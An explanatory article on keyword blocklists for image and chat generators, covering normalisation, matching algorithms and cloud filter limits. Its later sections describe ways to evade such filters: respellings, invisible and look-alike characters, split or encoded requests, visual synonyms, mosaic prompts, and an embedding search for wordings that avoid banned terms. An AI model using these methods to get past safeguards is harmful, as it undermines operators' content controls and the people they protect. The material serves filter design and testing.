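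Some characters are invisible. A soft hyphen marks where a word may break at the end of a line, and zero-width joiners and non-joiners control whether neighbouring letters connect. Text copied from a web page can contain a soft hyphen inside "dog", which looks normal on the screen but doesn't match the blocklist entry. Deleting all invisible characters solves this but damages text in some other languages. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Unicode Technical Standard 39, 2026) gives the example of a Persian word that means "a letter" with a non-joiner and "names of" without one. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is wrong without its non-joiner, and the Sinhala name of Sri Lanka needs a joiner to look right. The standard describes where these languages need such characters, so a filter can keep them there and delete them elsewhere.

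### Look-alike letters

NFKC doesn't replace letters with others that look like them. If the middle letter of "dоg" is a Cyrillic "о", NFKC leaves it unchanged and the word doesn't match the entry. Technical Standard 39 includes a file that maps about 6,565 characters to others they resemble. A program can use the file to replace the characters in two words, which gives each word a "skeleton", and the words are look-alikes if their skeletons are the same.

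The Consortium designed this method for identifiers, such as web addresses, where someone might register a name that looks like another. Prompts are ordinary text, and some are in languages that normally use the letters in the file. The Russian word "сор" (litter) has the same skeleton as "cop", so a filter that converted every prompt and banned "cop" would block Russian requests for pictures of litter. *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, by the developer paultendo, quotes the standard's warning that the mappings "should definitely not be used as a normalization of identifiers" and recommends using them only to detect and reject suspicious names.

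The file maps each of the 31 characters in the title to one letter or digit and NFKC maps it to another, because the file goes by what a character looks like and NFKC by what it stands for. The long s of eighteenth-century printing looks like an f, so the file turns "teſt" into "teft", whereas NFKC turns it into "test". The other 30 are styled forms of capital I, zero and one. The conflict does no harm if the filter applies NFKC first, because these characters have already changed by the time it consults the file. If it consults the file first, it misreads them.

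For prompts, a reasonable compromise is to convert look-alikes only in words that mix alphabets. Hardly anyone types "dog" with a Cyrillic "о" by accident, but the filter can leave "сор" alone because it is entirely Cyrillic. The filter shouldn't treat mixed scripts as a violation in themselves, because ordinary words such as the Japanese "Tシャツ" (T-shirt) mix them too.

### The match rules

The filter splits the text into words, usually at spaces and punctuation. If it splits at hyphens and apostrophes, it finds the word "dog" in both "dog-friendly" and "dog's". Many pattern-matching tools treat an underscore as a letter, so they don't find "dog" as a separate word in "my_dog.jpg".

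Under a whole-word rule, an entry matches only a complete word, not part of a longer one. Stream, a company that sells chat and moderation software, uses a version that ignores capitals and adjacent punctuation, so the entry "dogs" matches "Dogs, are great".

A stem rule strips grammatical endings from words before comparing them, so "dogs" becomes "dog". Stemming programs rely on rough spelling rules. The widely used Porter stemmer also reduces "dogged" to "dog", and it gives "university" and "universe" the same stem.

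A substring rule looks for the letters anywhere, including the middle of a word.

A regular expression is a pattern that describes a set of strings. In `\bdogs?\b`, the question mark makes the "s" optional and each `\b` requires the edge of a word, so the pattern matches "dog" and "dogs" but not "dogma". A pattern can easily match more text than intended. A sample pattern in Microsoft's *Quickstart* for its blocklists accepts "1" for "i", "@" for "a" and "$" for "s", so it matches eight spellings of "bias". Because the pattern doesn't require word edges, an ordinary regular-expression search would also find a match in "unbiased".

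Edit distance deals with misspellings. It is the smallest number of letters that someone has to insert, delete or replace to turn one word into another. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i letters of one word and the first j letters of the other. A program starts with D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j and fills in the rest of a table with this formula:

D(i, j) = min( D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c )

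The three options are to delete a letter, insert one, or pair up the two current letters, where c is 0 if they match and 1 if one must replace the other. The bottom corner of the table gives the distance between the complete words.

A filter that matches any string one edit away from "dog" will catch "doog", but it will also catch "fog", "log", "dig", "dot" and "do". With a 26-letter alphabet, 179 strings are one edit from "dog", and many are everyday words. "Dachshund" has 485 such neighbours, but almost none are words, so a filter can catch "dachsund" with little risk of matching ordinary words. Operators should therefore match misspellings only for longer entries.

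### What each wider rule costs

Suppose an operator bans "dog" and widens the match step by step. Each row in this table keeps all the matches from the rows above it:

| Match rule | Forbidden requests it adds | Permitted prompts it adds | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole word | "a dog on a sofa" | "a hot dog with mustard" | 1 and 1 |
| Stem | "two dogs on a sofa" | "a dogged climber" | 2 and 2 |
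| Substring | "a bulldog on a sofa" | "a sermon on dogma", "a chart of endogenous growth" | 3 and 4 |
| Substring after deleting spaces | "a d o g on a sofa" | "volunteers who do good", "an avocado green kitchen" | 4 and 6 |
| Whole word within one edit | "a doog on a sofa" | "a log cabin in fog" | 5 and 7 |

Each widening reduces the misses but increases the wrongful blocks, and "a puppy on a sofa" still gets through after the last step. These prompts are hand-picked, so the totals show only the direction of the trade-off. In real traffic the later steps would probably look worse. Few people type "d o g" with spaces, but deleting spaces blocks every prompt in which a word ending in "do" comes right before one starting with "g", as well as prompts like "a red ogre".

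The operator can catch "d o g" with fewer false matches by joining only runs of single letters, which leaves "do good" unchanged. But in "a d o g", the article joins the run too, so the filter has to look for "dog" inside "adog".

Programmers call wrongful blocks like the one on "dogma" the Scunthorpe problem. In April 1996, the internet provider AOL's profanity filter prevented people in Scunthorpe, an English town, from creating accounts because the second to fifth letters of the town's name spell an obscene word. In 2004, Craig Cockburn reported trouble with his workplace email because his job title, "software specialist", contains "Cialis", the name of a drug that spammers often advertise. In 2018, a hasty change to Google's shopping search blocked Burgundy wine, apparently because "Burgundy" contains "gun". In October 2026, the games publisher Chaosium gave the Scunthorpe problem as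 a primary reason for renaming a fictional god.

A whole-word rule would have let through Scunthorpe, the specialist and the wine, but not the glue guns that Google blocked at the same time. It works less well in German, where compounds are single words. A whole-word rule for "Hund" (dog) misses "Schäferhund" (German shepherd), while a substring rule also blocks "Jahrhundert" (century).

### Languages written without spaces

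Chinese, Japanese and Thai are written without spaces between words, so a filter can't use spaces to tell where words begin and end. It can instead use a segmenter, a program that estimates word boundaries from a dictionary or statistics. Segmenters are most likely to make mistakes with new slang and unusual names, and if one splits a listed word in two, the filter misses it.

The other option is a substring search, which runs into the "do good" problem in ordinary text. The Japanese word "いぬ" (*inu*, "dog") also matches "かわいいぬいぐるみ" (*kawaii nuigurumi*, "a cute stuffed toy"), where い ends one word and ぬ begins the next. An operator can combine the methods by searching for substrings first, then running the segmenter on the prompts that match and discarding matches that straddle two words.

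Very short entries are risky in Chinese because a single character can be a word on its own and also part of many others. In July 2011, amid claims that the former leader Jiang Zemin had died, Chinese web searches for "Jiang" stopped working. The character for his surname also means "river" and appears in the Chinese name of the Yangtze, so searches about rivers failed too. An entry with his full name would have avoided this. Segmentation wouldn't have helped someone searching only for "river", because that word and the banned surname are the same character.

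### Searching for thousands of terms at once

The simplest search program tries each entry at every position in the prompt. With 10,000 entries and a prompt of 500 characters, it makes about 5 million attempts. The Aho-Corasick algorithm, which Alfred Aho and Margaret Corasick published in 1975, reads the prompt once and looks for all the entries together.

Suppose the list contains "dog", "ogre" and "rescue", and someone types the hashtag "#dogrescue". The program first arranges the list as a tree whose root represents no letters. One branch runs through "d" and "do" to "dog", another through "o", "og" and "ogr" to "ogre", and a third through "r", "re", "res", "resc" and "rescu" to "rescue". Counting the root, the tree has 14 nodes.

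The program then gives each node a fallback link to use when the next letter doesn't fit. The link leads to the longest ending of the node's letters that is also a node in the tree. "Dog" ends in "og", the start of "ogre", so its link leads to "og". The link from "ogre" leads to "re", the start of "rescue". If no ending is in the tree, the link leads to the root.

To search, the program reads one letter at a time and follows the matching branch. If there isn't one, it follows fallback links until it finds a node that has the right branch or arrives at the root. The "#" leaves it at the root, and the rest goes like this:

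| Letter | Fallback | New node | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | | d | |
| o | | do | |
| g | | dog | "dog" |
| r | to "og" | ogr | |
| e | | ogre | "ogre" |
| s | to "re" | res | |
| c | | resc | |
| u | | rescu | |
| e | | rescue | "rescue" |

The program finds all three overlapping words without rereading a letter. If one entry ends another, as "dog" ends "bulldog", the program reports both when it reaches the node for the longer entry.

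Building the tree and its links takes time proportional to the total number of letters in the list, and the operator has to do it only when the list changes. If the prompt has n letters and z matches, the search takes time proportional to n + z. Fallbacks don't change this, because the program can't make more of them than it has read letters. Each letter takes it at most one level deeper into the tree, and each fallback brings it up at least one level. A longer list takes up more memory, but a prompt of 500 characters needs at most 1,000 moves whether the list has three entries or 10,000.

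If the list contains only single words and the filter matches only whole words, it can look up each word of the prompt in a hash table instead of using the tree. Aho-Corasick is useful for substrings, phrases and text without spaces. It can also be limited to whole words by checking the characters on either side of each match. Matching by regular expression or edit distance requires other methods. Running thousands of separate regular expressions on every prompt can be slow, which may be why Stream allows at most 100 patterns in a regular-expression filter.

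### Exceptions

The search returns matches with their positions, and the filter then discards those that an exception covers. An operator who bans "dog" will want exceptions for "hot dog" and, under a substring rule, "dogma". In 2008, the New Zealand town of Whakatāne had to make an exception for its own name because the filter on its free wireless service compared words by sound, and the name's first syllable sounded too much like an English swear word.

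An exception should cancel only the match it covers. Suppose a filter blocks "dog" but makes an exception for "hot dog". The prompt "a dog eating a hot dog" contains two matches, and the exception covers only the second, so the filter should still block the prompt. If the filter approved every prompt that contained "hot dog", anyone could get a picture of a dog by adding those words. Even a correctly applied exception can cause a miss, since "hot dog" in "a hot dog panting in the sun" refers to the animal.

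Exceptions also can't fix a rule that is far too broad. An operator could search a dictionary for words containing "dog", but nobody can list every word pair like "avocado green".

### What to do with a match

Refusing the prompt is the easiest action to implement and explain, but it is also the worst for the user when the match is wrong. It therefore suits entries that nearly always match correctly, such as "spaniel" in the earlier example, better than entries like "boxer".

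Deleting the blocked word gives the user a picture, but it may be the wrong one. If the filter deletes "dog" from "a dog walker with six leashes", the image model may well draw six dogs anyway.

Deletion also needs a second pass, because the letters on either side of the gap join and can form a blocked word. Deleting "dog" from "ddogog" leaves "dog", and "dddogogog" takes three passes to clear. The filter has to repeat the search until it finds nothing. The repetition always ends because each deletion shortens the text. Each pass has to cover the entire list, since removing one entry can create another. If "cat" is also on the list, deleting it from "docatg" leaves "dog". Replacing the deleted word with a space stops the letters from joining, but an image model might still draw a dog from "d og".

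Rewriting replaces the word with something else, but a fixed replacement can produce nonsense. In 2001, Yahoo Mail began replacing certain programming terms in emails to keep out malicious code. It changed "eval" to "review" even inside other words, so "medieval" became "medireview". A language model can rewrite the whole prompt more sensibly, as in DALL·E 3, but the filter should check the new text too, in case the model has added a listed word.

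A warning asks the user to confirm or rephrase the request. This suits entries that often match harmless prompts, because someone who wants a picture of a prizefighter loses only a few seconds. It does little to stop someone who wants a forbidden picture, since they can confirm the request.

Human reviewers can consider context, but they are slow. In the earlier example of a million prompts, the filter blocked 10,690. Reviewing each for 30 seconds would take one person about 89 hours, and most users would not wait that long for a picture. An operator can reserve review for a few serious entries on the list, or do it afterwards to improve the list.

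Whatever action the filter takes, the log should record the original text, the matched entry, its position in the text, the version of the list and any exception that cancelled the match. Records of cancelled matches help a reviewer find exceptions that are too broad. Prompts can contain personal information, so the operator should delete old records and limit who can read the log.

### Azure and Bedrock

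Microsoft and Amazon both sell keyword filters that customers can fill with their own terms. Microsoft offers one in Azure AI Content Safety, a service that checks text for other applications, and a separate version, for which it lists different limits, for models that customers run on its Foundry platform. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, includes word filters in Bedrock, its service for running generative models. The European Sovereign Cloud edition of AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes these filters and warns that features may vary by region. AWS's *GuardrailWordConfig* gives the character limit.

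| | Azure AI Content Safety | Microsoft Foundry models | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match types | Plain text or regular expression | Exact match or regular expression | Exact match |
| Number of terms | 10,000 across all lists | 10,000 in one list | 10,000 |
| Length of an entry | 128 characters | 1,000 characters | Three words and 100 characters |
| Action on a match | Reports the match to the application, and can skip the classifiers | Returns an error for a prompt, cuts off a response | Blocks with a set message, or only reports the match |

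Azure AI Content Safety and Bedrock allow at most 10,000 terms, which is the minimum size of the keyword library in China's national standard. A provider that loaded the smallest permitted library would have to delete terms to make room for the weekly additions.

Only the two Microsoft products can match the word pairs from the previous section. A customer could pair "boxer" with "leash" using the pattern `boxer.*leash|leash.*boxer`, which accepts the words in either order. Bedrock does not support regular expressions, but customers can set the action separately for prompts and responses. Its report-only setting is useful for testing new terms and lets the customer's own program apply exceptions before deciding what to do.

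Bedrock's word filters support only English, French and Spanish, although its newer classifiers cover dozens of languages. AWS warns in *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* that its safeguards are "ineffective" in unsupported languages, so a customer with German or Japanese users shouldn't rely on the word filters. Comparing characters shouldn't depend on the language, so the restriction suggests that the filter processes text in some language-specific way, perhaps when splitting it into words.

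According to Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, the service accepts up to 10,000 characters of text per call by default, and customers have to split longer prompts. If a split falls in the middle of "dog", neither piece contains the word. Overlapping the pieces by one character less than the longest entry prevents this. For a plain-text entry of the maximum length, the overlap is 127 characters.

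A customer can't tell from the terms "plain text" and "exact match" how a filter treats capitals, plurals or parts of words. Microsoft's example of the entry "bleed" doesn't show this either, because the sample sentence contains "bleed" as a separate word, which would match under either a whole-word or a substring rule. A customer can find out by adding "dog" to a test list and submitting "Dog", "dogs", "dogma", "ｄｏｇ" and "d o g". On Azure, it is best to wait a few minutes before testing, because a new entry can take about five minutes to take effect and the filter may miss matches until then.

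## How people reword or disguise a prompt, and which check catches it

Someone who wants a picture of a dog from a service that bans the word "dog" can disguise the word so that the filter doesn't recognise it, or ask for the animal in other words. An operator can often restore a disguised word with a fixed rule. Synonyms and descriptions are ordinary language with no original word to restore, and banning them also blocks innocent requests.

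The first three methods in this table are disguises:

| Method | Example | Step it defeats | Check that catches it | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed spelling, look-alike or invisible characters | "d0g" | Normalising the text | Wider normalisation, edit distance | Loose respellings such as "dawg" |
| Splitting | "d o g", or part of the word in each message | Finding whole words | Joining single letters, checking the assembled request | Pieces requested in separate conversations |
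| Encoding or another language | "grj", "perro" | Comparing the text with English entries | Decoding or translating first | Private codes, languages the filter reads badly |
| Synonym or description | "a loyal four-legged friend" | The choice of words on the list | A check on meaning or on the finished picture | Whatever those checks misjudge |

### The model has to understand the disguise

A disguise works only if the filter misses the word and the model still recognizes it. Early image generators often didn't recognize disguised words, probably because they had seen few pictures of dogs labelled "d0g". *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), a study of attacks on fact-checking software, explains that look-alike and invisible characters can turn a word into an "unknown" token or the wrong word pieces. This may hide the word from a classifier, but it can also hide the word from the generator.

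Someone can disguise a prompt with a control character that reverses the order of letters on the screen, so that the stored letters "god" appear as "dog". A person reading the prompt sees a request for a dog, but the model receives "god" and may well draw a deity.

A model can also respond to text that means nothing to a person. *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* (2022) reports that the image generator often drew birds when given two nonsense words. The researchers had noticed gibberish text in its pictures and fed it back as a prompt. The effect was unreliable, and another nonsense phrase produced insects only some of the time.

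Language models have made disguises easier to use. When GPT-4 rewrites a prompt for DALL·E 3, it may turn a misspelling that the image model couldn't read into a clear English description. In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues expected GPT-4 to struggle with a long series of encoding instructions but thought that models with better access to code tools would soon manage. Chat systems now run code routinely, and they read common encodings and less widely used languages much better than they did then.

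The operator can also use this ability, by having a model decode the prompt and then running the filter on the plain version. The risk is greatest when the generator can decode a disguise that the filter can't, as when the only filter on a powerful language model is a simple word list.

### Changed spelling, and what happened on Instagram

"D0g", "doog" and "dawg" are all easy to read as "dog". A table of substitutions can turn the zero back into an "o", and a rule that allows one edit finds "doog". "Dawg" is two edits away, and allowing two would cause even more false matches. The operator can add "dawg" to the list, but users can invent new spellings faster than the operator can add them.

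The best evidence on how people respond to banned words comes from Instagram. In 2012, the company blocked searches for several hashtags that promoted eating disorders and put warnings on others. Stevie Chancellor and colleagues at Georgia Tech studied 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that people had switched to altered spellings, which became more complicated over time. Participation and support were 15–30% higher in the groups that used the altered spellings. According to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), posts with altered tags also discussed self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the wider community.

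The second half of that headline, "It Makes It Worse", goes further than the evidence. People who follow a restricted tag to a new spelling may already be the most committed members, and their posts might have been just as worrying without the restrictions.

A later study, *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017), examined more than two million Instagram posts from the same kind of community. Altered spellings became more common over time and moved further from the originals. In the title, the second tag is one edit from the first and the third is two edits away, so a filter that catches only spellings within one edit of the original would miss the third. Stewart and colleagues also point out that unusual spelling helps a group build solidarity and distinguish itself from outsiders, so avoiding the restrictions probably wasn't the only motive.

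TikTok users later adopted coded words, often called "algospeak", such as "unalive" for "kill". A code word meant for strangers has to become widely known, and a moderator can then add it to a blocklist. The same is true of hashtags, because other people must search for the same spelling. A misspelling in a prompt only has to work on the model, so each user can make up a new one and never share it. The Instagram studies therefore show that people will respell banned words, but spellings in prompts could probably vary more than those studies suggest.

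Chancellor suggested leaving the tags searchable and showing links to help organisations. Her team also proposed that Instagram suggest recovery-related terms in the search box. *The romanticisation of mental health problems in adolescents and its implications*, a later review, recommends showing more recovery content and trying to detect new variants early. A generative service could offer help when a prompt matches a blocklist entry about self-harm. This would be more useful to a distressed person than a refusal and might give them less reason to try another spelling.

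### Look-alike and invisible characters

Spammers and phishers used look-alike and invisible characters before generative AI became popular. *Fall of Giants* (2021) describes a 2018 phishing campaign in which attackers put zero-width characters into malicious web addresses to get past Microsoft Office 365's checks. The paper also identifies 24 such characters that could disrupt the step in which language software converts text to numbers.

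The best-known experiment, *Bad Characters* (2022) by Nicholas Boucher and colleagues, tested invisible characters, look-alike characters, characters that change the display order, and backspaces that hide letters on the screen. The targets ranged from translation systems to search engines.

The attacker in these tests could see a system's answers but not how it worked inside. A search program tried edits, kept those that worsened the results most and combined them into new candidates, with a limit on the total number of changes. One change could significantly worsen a vulnerable system's results, and three were enough to break most of the models. The attack also worked on commercial systems from Microsoft and Google.

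These numbers don't measure how often prompts get past filters. Boucher and colleagues wanted software to misread the text without a person noticing any change. Someone requesting a forbidden picture needs the generator to read the prompt correctly, and usually doesn't care how the prompt looks, because no person sees it before the model acts on it. An invisible change mainly helps deceive a reviewer who reads the log later.

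The filter can undo most of these changes by normalising its copy of the prompt, with the exceptions described earlier for Persian, Malayalam and other languages. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), which tested how GPT models understand altered computer code, points to the Unicode Consortium's published tables of look-alikes. An attacker who takes characters from those tables gains little against a filter that uses the same tables. New look-alikes can still get through, but the model will read only some of them as the intended word. For example, an image generator given "clog", which looks like "dog" in certain fonts, will draw a shoe.

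Another defence is to turn the text into a picture and read it with optical character recognition (OCR), which recovers what a person would see. This makes sense for email, where the text has to deceive a human reader, but it can be the wrong check for a prompt, because the model receives the stored letters. If those letters are "god" and the screen shows "dog", an OCR filter with "dog" on its blocklist will block a request for a god. Boucher and others attacked OCR in a follow-up paper in 2023.

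An operator can't rely on phones or networks to remove look-alike and invisible characters before a prompt reaches the filter. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found that these characters survived delivery by SMS and by RCS, a newer messaging standard, and looked the same on Android and iOS. Their presence doesn't prove bad intent, since *Tuning for TraceTarnish* (2025) uses them to confuse programs that identify authors by their writing style. It is better to clean them from the filter's copy of the prompt than to refuse every prompt that contains one.

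### Splitting a word or a request

"D o g" defeats a filter that looks for whole words, unless the filter first joins runs of single letters.

Chatbot users can also split a word by defining its parts in one message and combining them in the next. For example, a user can say that X means "do" and Y means "g", then ask for a picture of an XY, so that no message contains "dog". Glukhov and colleagues note that earlier researchers had bypassed checks on language models with similarly simple instructions to join pieces of text.

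When a user splits a request across several messages, the chat model has to combine the pieces into one prompt for the image model. A filter on that final prompt can find "dog" even though the filter on each message couldn't. It will miss the request if the chat model writes a description instead, such as "a small, furry pet with floppy ears", which needs a different check.

A user can split a blocked request across several prompts. If a service blocks pictures of dogs, a user could ask for a wolf, then ask the service to make it smaller, give it floppy ears and add a collar. Each instruction is harmless, but the last picture shows a dog. An operator can catch this by checking the picture after every edit.

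Searching the whole conversation would catch some split words, but it would also cause more accidental matches. "Boxer" and "leash" are a fairly specific pair in one sentence, but in an hour-long chat the user might mention a boxer's fight at the beginning and ask about a cat's leash at the end. The operator can reduce these errors by requiring the two words to occur close together, though users could then move them further apart. The operator would also have to retain more personal information, and the search would still miss pieces that the user puts in separate conversations or accounts.

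### Encodings and other languages

Moving each letter of "dog" three places along the alphabet gives "grj". A computer can undo this easily, but a filter that compares the text with an English blocklist containing "dog" won't find a match. The Spanish word "perro" also gets past this filter, although a Spanish speaker who types it isn't disguising anything.

The operator can try a few common decodings and search each result. This works against well-known codes, but the number of versions to search grows quickly if users combine codes. With ten decodings and up to three layers, the filter would have to search 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 versions of each prompt, besides the original. A user can also define a new code inside the prompt.

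Each decoded version of a prompt that the filter checks is another chance to block a harmless prompt. If the list contains "jolly" and the filter tries every alphabet shift, it will also block "cheer", because moving each letter seven places turns "cheer" into "jolly". It makes more sense to decode only text that looks encoded and to check the plain text that the language model sends to the image generator. If the model decoded the prompt, that text may contain the forbidden word unencoded.

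To check prompts in other languages, the operator can either translate a copy into English first or write a separate blocklist for each language with native speakers. A single list covering every language would bring back wrongful blocks like the one on candy canes. Translation can lose the relevant meaning, especially in short prompts, because the translator must choose one sense of an ambiguous word.

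Rare languages are the hardest to filter, because there may be little text for testing the translator and no one on staff who can judge the matches. If a multilingual language model processes the prompt first, the image model may still produce what it describes. Five years ago, an operator could often assume it wouldn't. Refusing every language the filter doesn't support would block these prompts but exclude everyone who speaks one of those languages. An operator can instead test which languages produce recognisable pictures and, where the filter supports those languages poorly, send the prompts to a stronger check.

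### Synonyms, descriptions and "visual synonyms"

No normalisation rule turns "a loyal four-legged friend" into "a dog". Adding the phrase to the blocklist might stop one user from getting a dog, but it would also block people who use the phrase to mean another animal.

A broader word can produce the forbidden thing when that thing dominates the pictures in its category. For this reason, *On Copyright Risks of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) replaced "bitcoin" with "cryptocurrency". An operator that bans both words to stop bitcoin logos also blocks general illustrations about cryptocurrency. The paper also used words with two meanings. It changed "marvel superhero" to "marvel at the hero", where "marvel" is a verb but the model could still associate it with the company.

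OpenAI used the term "visual synonyms" in its DALL·E 2 documentation in 2022, giving ketchup in place of blood as an example. It wrote that preventing their use would require prompt classifiers trained on the content that prompts lead to, as well as on explicit wording. In the later DALL·E 3 documentation, OpenAI defined visual synonyms by the user's intent to get a forbidden picture, which distinguishes them from innocent prompts that sometimes led an early version of the model to produce suggestive images. This distinction is useful for describing behaviour but hard to enforce, because a horror fan who wants a picture of blood and someone painting a fence could both type "spilled red paint".

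Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *AEGIS* why even a check based on embeddings can miss these prompts. They give the example of "a bloody crime", "spilled red paint" and "spilled blue paint". The two paint prompts are close to each other as text and far from the crime prompt, but in a picture the red paint may look more like the blood than like the blue paint.

Image generators of this type start with random noise and remove it in steps. Huang and colleagues compared the intermediate results and found that visual synonyms resembled harmless prompts early in the process and became more like explicitly forbidden ones later. A check on the prompt can't detect this change because it runs before the process starts.

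Their defence changes the model's calculations while it generates the picture. They traced forbidden content to a small number of attention heads, parts of the model that combine information from the text and the developing image. When forbidden content appears, the defence pushes those heads away from it. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old open model, this cut the success rate of visual synonyms to 0% for violence and 3% for nudity. Explicit requests and other attacks succeeded at most 9% of the time. The defence is also meant to preserve harmless pictures of similar things, such as ketchup, which broader suppression can spoil.

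This method needs access to the model's internal workings, so a company that only sends prompts to someone else's model can't use it. The operator also has to find the relevant heads again for each model. A check on the finished image is easier to add and can catch a dog whatever words the prompt used. It can still be wrong, since ketchup on a white shirt can look exactly like blood.

Operators can use language models to find likely substitutes for blocked words. *Moderator* (2024), a system for enforcing content rules on image generators, asks a language model for ten synonyms and for indirect descriptions that don't contain the original word. The single-word synonyms are reasonable candidates for the blocklist once tested on ordinary prompts. The descriptions are usually better as test cases for the image check, because blocking a phrase such as "four-legged friend" would stop too many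 harmless prompts.

Rewording a prompt still gets past some combinations of checks. In *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested natural-language rewording on an open Stable Diffusion model with one image checker and report a success rate of up to 74.47%. They counted an attempt as successful if any of four pictures got through.

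Honest users also reword prompts after a wrongful block. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026) describes a first attempt to use DALL·E 2, in July 2022, with a request for pictures combining two themes of a famous twentieth-century painter. The service refused the prompt, which the paper describes as entirely reasonable, and warned that further violations could lead to automatic suspension. In a log, a confused artist trying several other wordings can look much like someone trying to evade the filter. An operator should review the original refusal before treating repeated attempts as evidence of bad intent.

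### Why one string can't settle the matter

Glukhov and colleagues argue that, even in theory, no check on a single piece of text can reliably recognise all forbidden content. They distinguish semantic rules, which concern meaning ("no descriptions of dogs"), from syntactic rules, which concern patterns in the text ("no text containing the letters d-o-g"). A keyword filter can always apply the syntactic rule correctly, but text that passes may still describe a dog.

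A prompt can include a program that decodes another part of the prompt, so checking the prompt's meaning can require predicting what that program will do. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computer science, shows that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

The researchers acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real prompts and computers, which are finite. Even under the theorem, an operator could run the decoding program for a limited time and refuse the prompt if the result is still unclear. This would wrongly block some useful programs, but it wouldn't require a perfect decision about every program.

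The second argument concerns the text that a model produces. Suppose a chatbot's rule forbids "a dog asleep on a sofa" but permits "a park bench at dawn". A simplified version of the proof goes like this:

1. The user defines a reversible code, g, that swaps the two sentences and leaves all other text unchanged.
2. The model follows the instruction to apply g, so it writes the sentence about the bench when it would otherwise have written the one about the dog.
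3. The user applies the reverse code, g⁻¹, and recovers the forbidden sentence.
4. If encoding doesn't make forbidden content acceptable, the sentence about the bench must now be forbidden too.
5. The same argument works for any permitted sentence, so the rule must forbid everything or permit everything.

Under these assumptions, the set P of permitted strings must be either empty or all of Σⁿ, the set of all strings up to length n, but the assumptions are much stronger than they first appear.

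The user must already know the forbidden sentence to define the code in step 1, so they learn nothing from the model. Glukhov and colleagues recognise that a practical attacker would need a code they could define without knowing the answer. A simple one, such as the three-letter shift, usually produces gibberish. A filter could block gibberish, but it would also stop people who have a good reason to ask for encoded text, and it would miss more elaborate codes that hide a message in normal sentences.

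Step 2 assumes that the model can apply the code accurately. This was doubtful in 2023, as the researchers said, but it is much more plausible for current models with code tools.

Step 4 is the weakest in practice because it treats a possible hidden meaning as an actual one. Any request about a park bench could be code for a dog, but almost none are. A filter has to estimate how likely a text is to break the rule and accept some errors. The proof shows that the filter can't be certain from the text alone, but it doesn't show that the filter will often be wrong.

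The proof also assumes that the check sees only the output. The instruction to use the code usually appears in the user's prompt, so a system that examines both has more evidence. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their strict result doesn't cover such a system, though they expect it to have trouble with programs and with requests split into parts. The proof applies even less well to image generators. A picture of a dog normally has to look like a dog to be useful, whatever code the user typed, so a check on the picture doesn't have to decode the prompt. A user could in principle ask for a scrambled picture and restore it later, but the generator would have to scramble it accurately.

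A user who splits a request into parts doesn't need to disguise it in code. Suppose a service forbids plans for a kennel. Someone could ask for plans for a small wooden box, a sloping roof and an arched opening in three separate conversations. The service permits each answer, and the user combines them. Glukhov and colleagues call this a "mosaic prompt" and use malicious software as their example, because many of its components also have legitimate uses.

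This argument holds only if the user knows which parts to request and how to fit them together, and couldn't easily produce those parts themselves. Letters of the alphabet can form any forbidden text, but a chatbot that supplies the letters hasn't helped anyone write it. The risk is greater when the parts are hard to make and easy to assemble.

In the most extreme version, the system is allowed to give only two answers, such as "yes" and "no". The user asks the model to convert a forbidden text to binary code and requests one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a text of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 requests, or 160 days at 100 requests a day. The pattern would be obvious to anyone monitoring the account. The researchers acknowledge that the attack also requires the system to accept the instructions for converting the text.

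They recommend treating this as a computer security problem, by limiting what each user can access and monitoring what users do over time. For cases that need a strict guarantee, they suggest allowing only approved inputs and outputs. For example, an image service could offer a menu of "cat", "horse" and "rabbit", with a stock of checked pictures for each. Users couldn't submit a disguised request for a dog, but they also couldn't get anything the operator hadn't thought of, which removes most of the reason for using a generative model.

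## Automated search with a penalty on banned words

A program can look for substitutes for a banned word by taking a request that the filter blocks, trying other wordings, and keeping the one closest in meaning to the original that contains nothing on the blocklist. Because it compares embeddings, it can find wordings that a person probably wouldn't think of, including strings that aren't words. Operators can run such a program to look for gaps in their own filters, and people who want forbidden pictures can run it too.

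### The score

Mathematicians call this constrained optimisation, which means finding the best option among those that meet a condition. Let t be the blocked request (the target) and p a candidate prompt. Let s(p, t) be the cosine similarity of their embeddings and b(p) the number of banned words in p. The task is then:

maximise s(p, t), subject to b(p) = 0

Hard exclusion applies the condition exactly. The program throws out every candidate that contains a banned word and picks the most similar of the rest. A banned-token penalty leaves those candidates in and lowers their score:

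score(p) = s(p, t) − λ × b(p)

The tester chooses λ (lambda), the amount that each banned word takes off the score.

Suppose a service bans "dog" and "puppy", and the search may return only one word. With invented similarities to "dog", the scores come out like this:

| Word | Banned | Similarity | Score at λ = 0.05 | Score at λ = 0.12 | Score at λ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | Yes | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
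| "puppy" | Yes | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| "canine" | No | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| "hound" | No | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

With λ at 0.05, "dog" still has the highest score, 0.95, so the search returns the word the filter blocks. "Dog" and "canine" tie when λ is 0.12, and "canine" wins above that. Hard exclusion returns "canine" immediately and has no λ to set.

In general, let s* be the similarity of the best permitted candidate. The penalty leads to a permitted prompt if, for every candidate p that contains a banned word,

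λ > (s(p, t) − s*) / b(p)

For "dog" this is (1.00 − 0.88) / 1 = 0.12, and for "puppy" it is 0.04. A tester who doesn't know s* can set λ above 2, the largest possible difference between two cosine similarities. The search with the penalty then always returns the same winner as hard exclusion.

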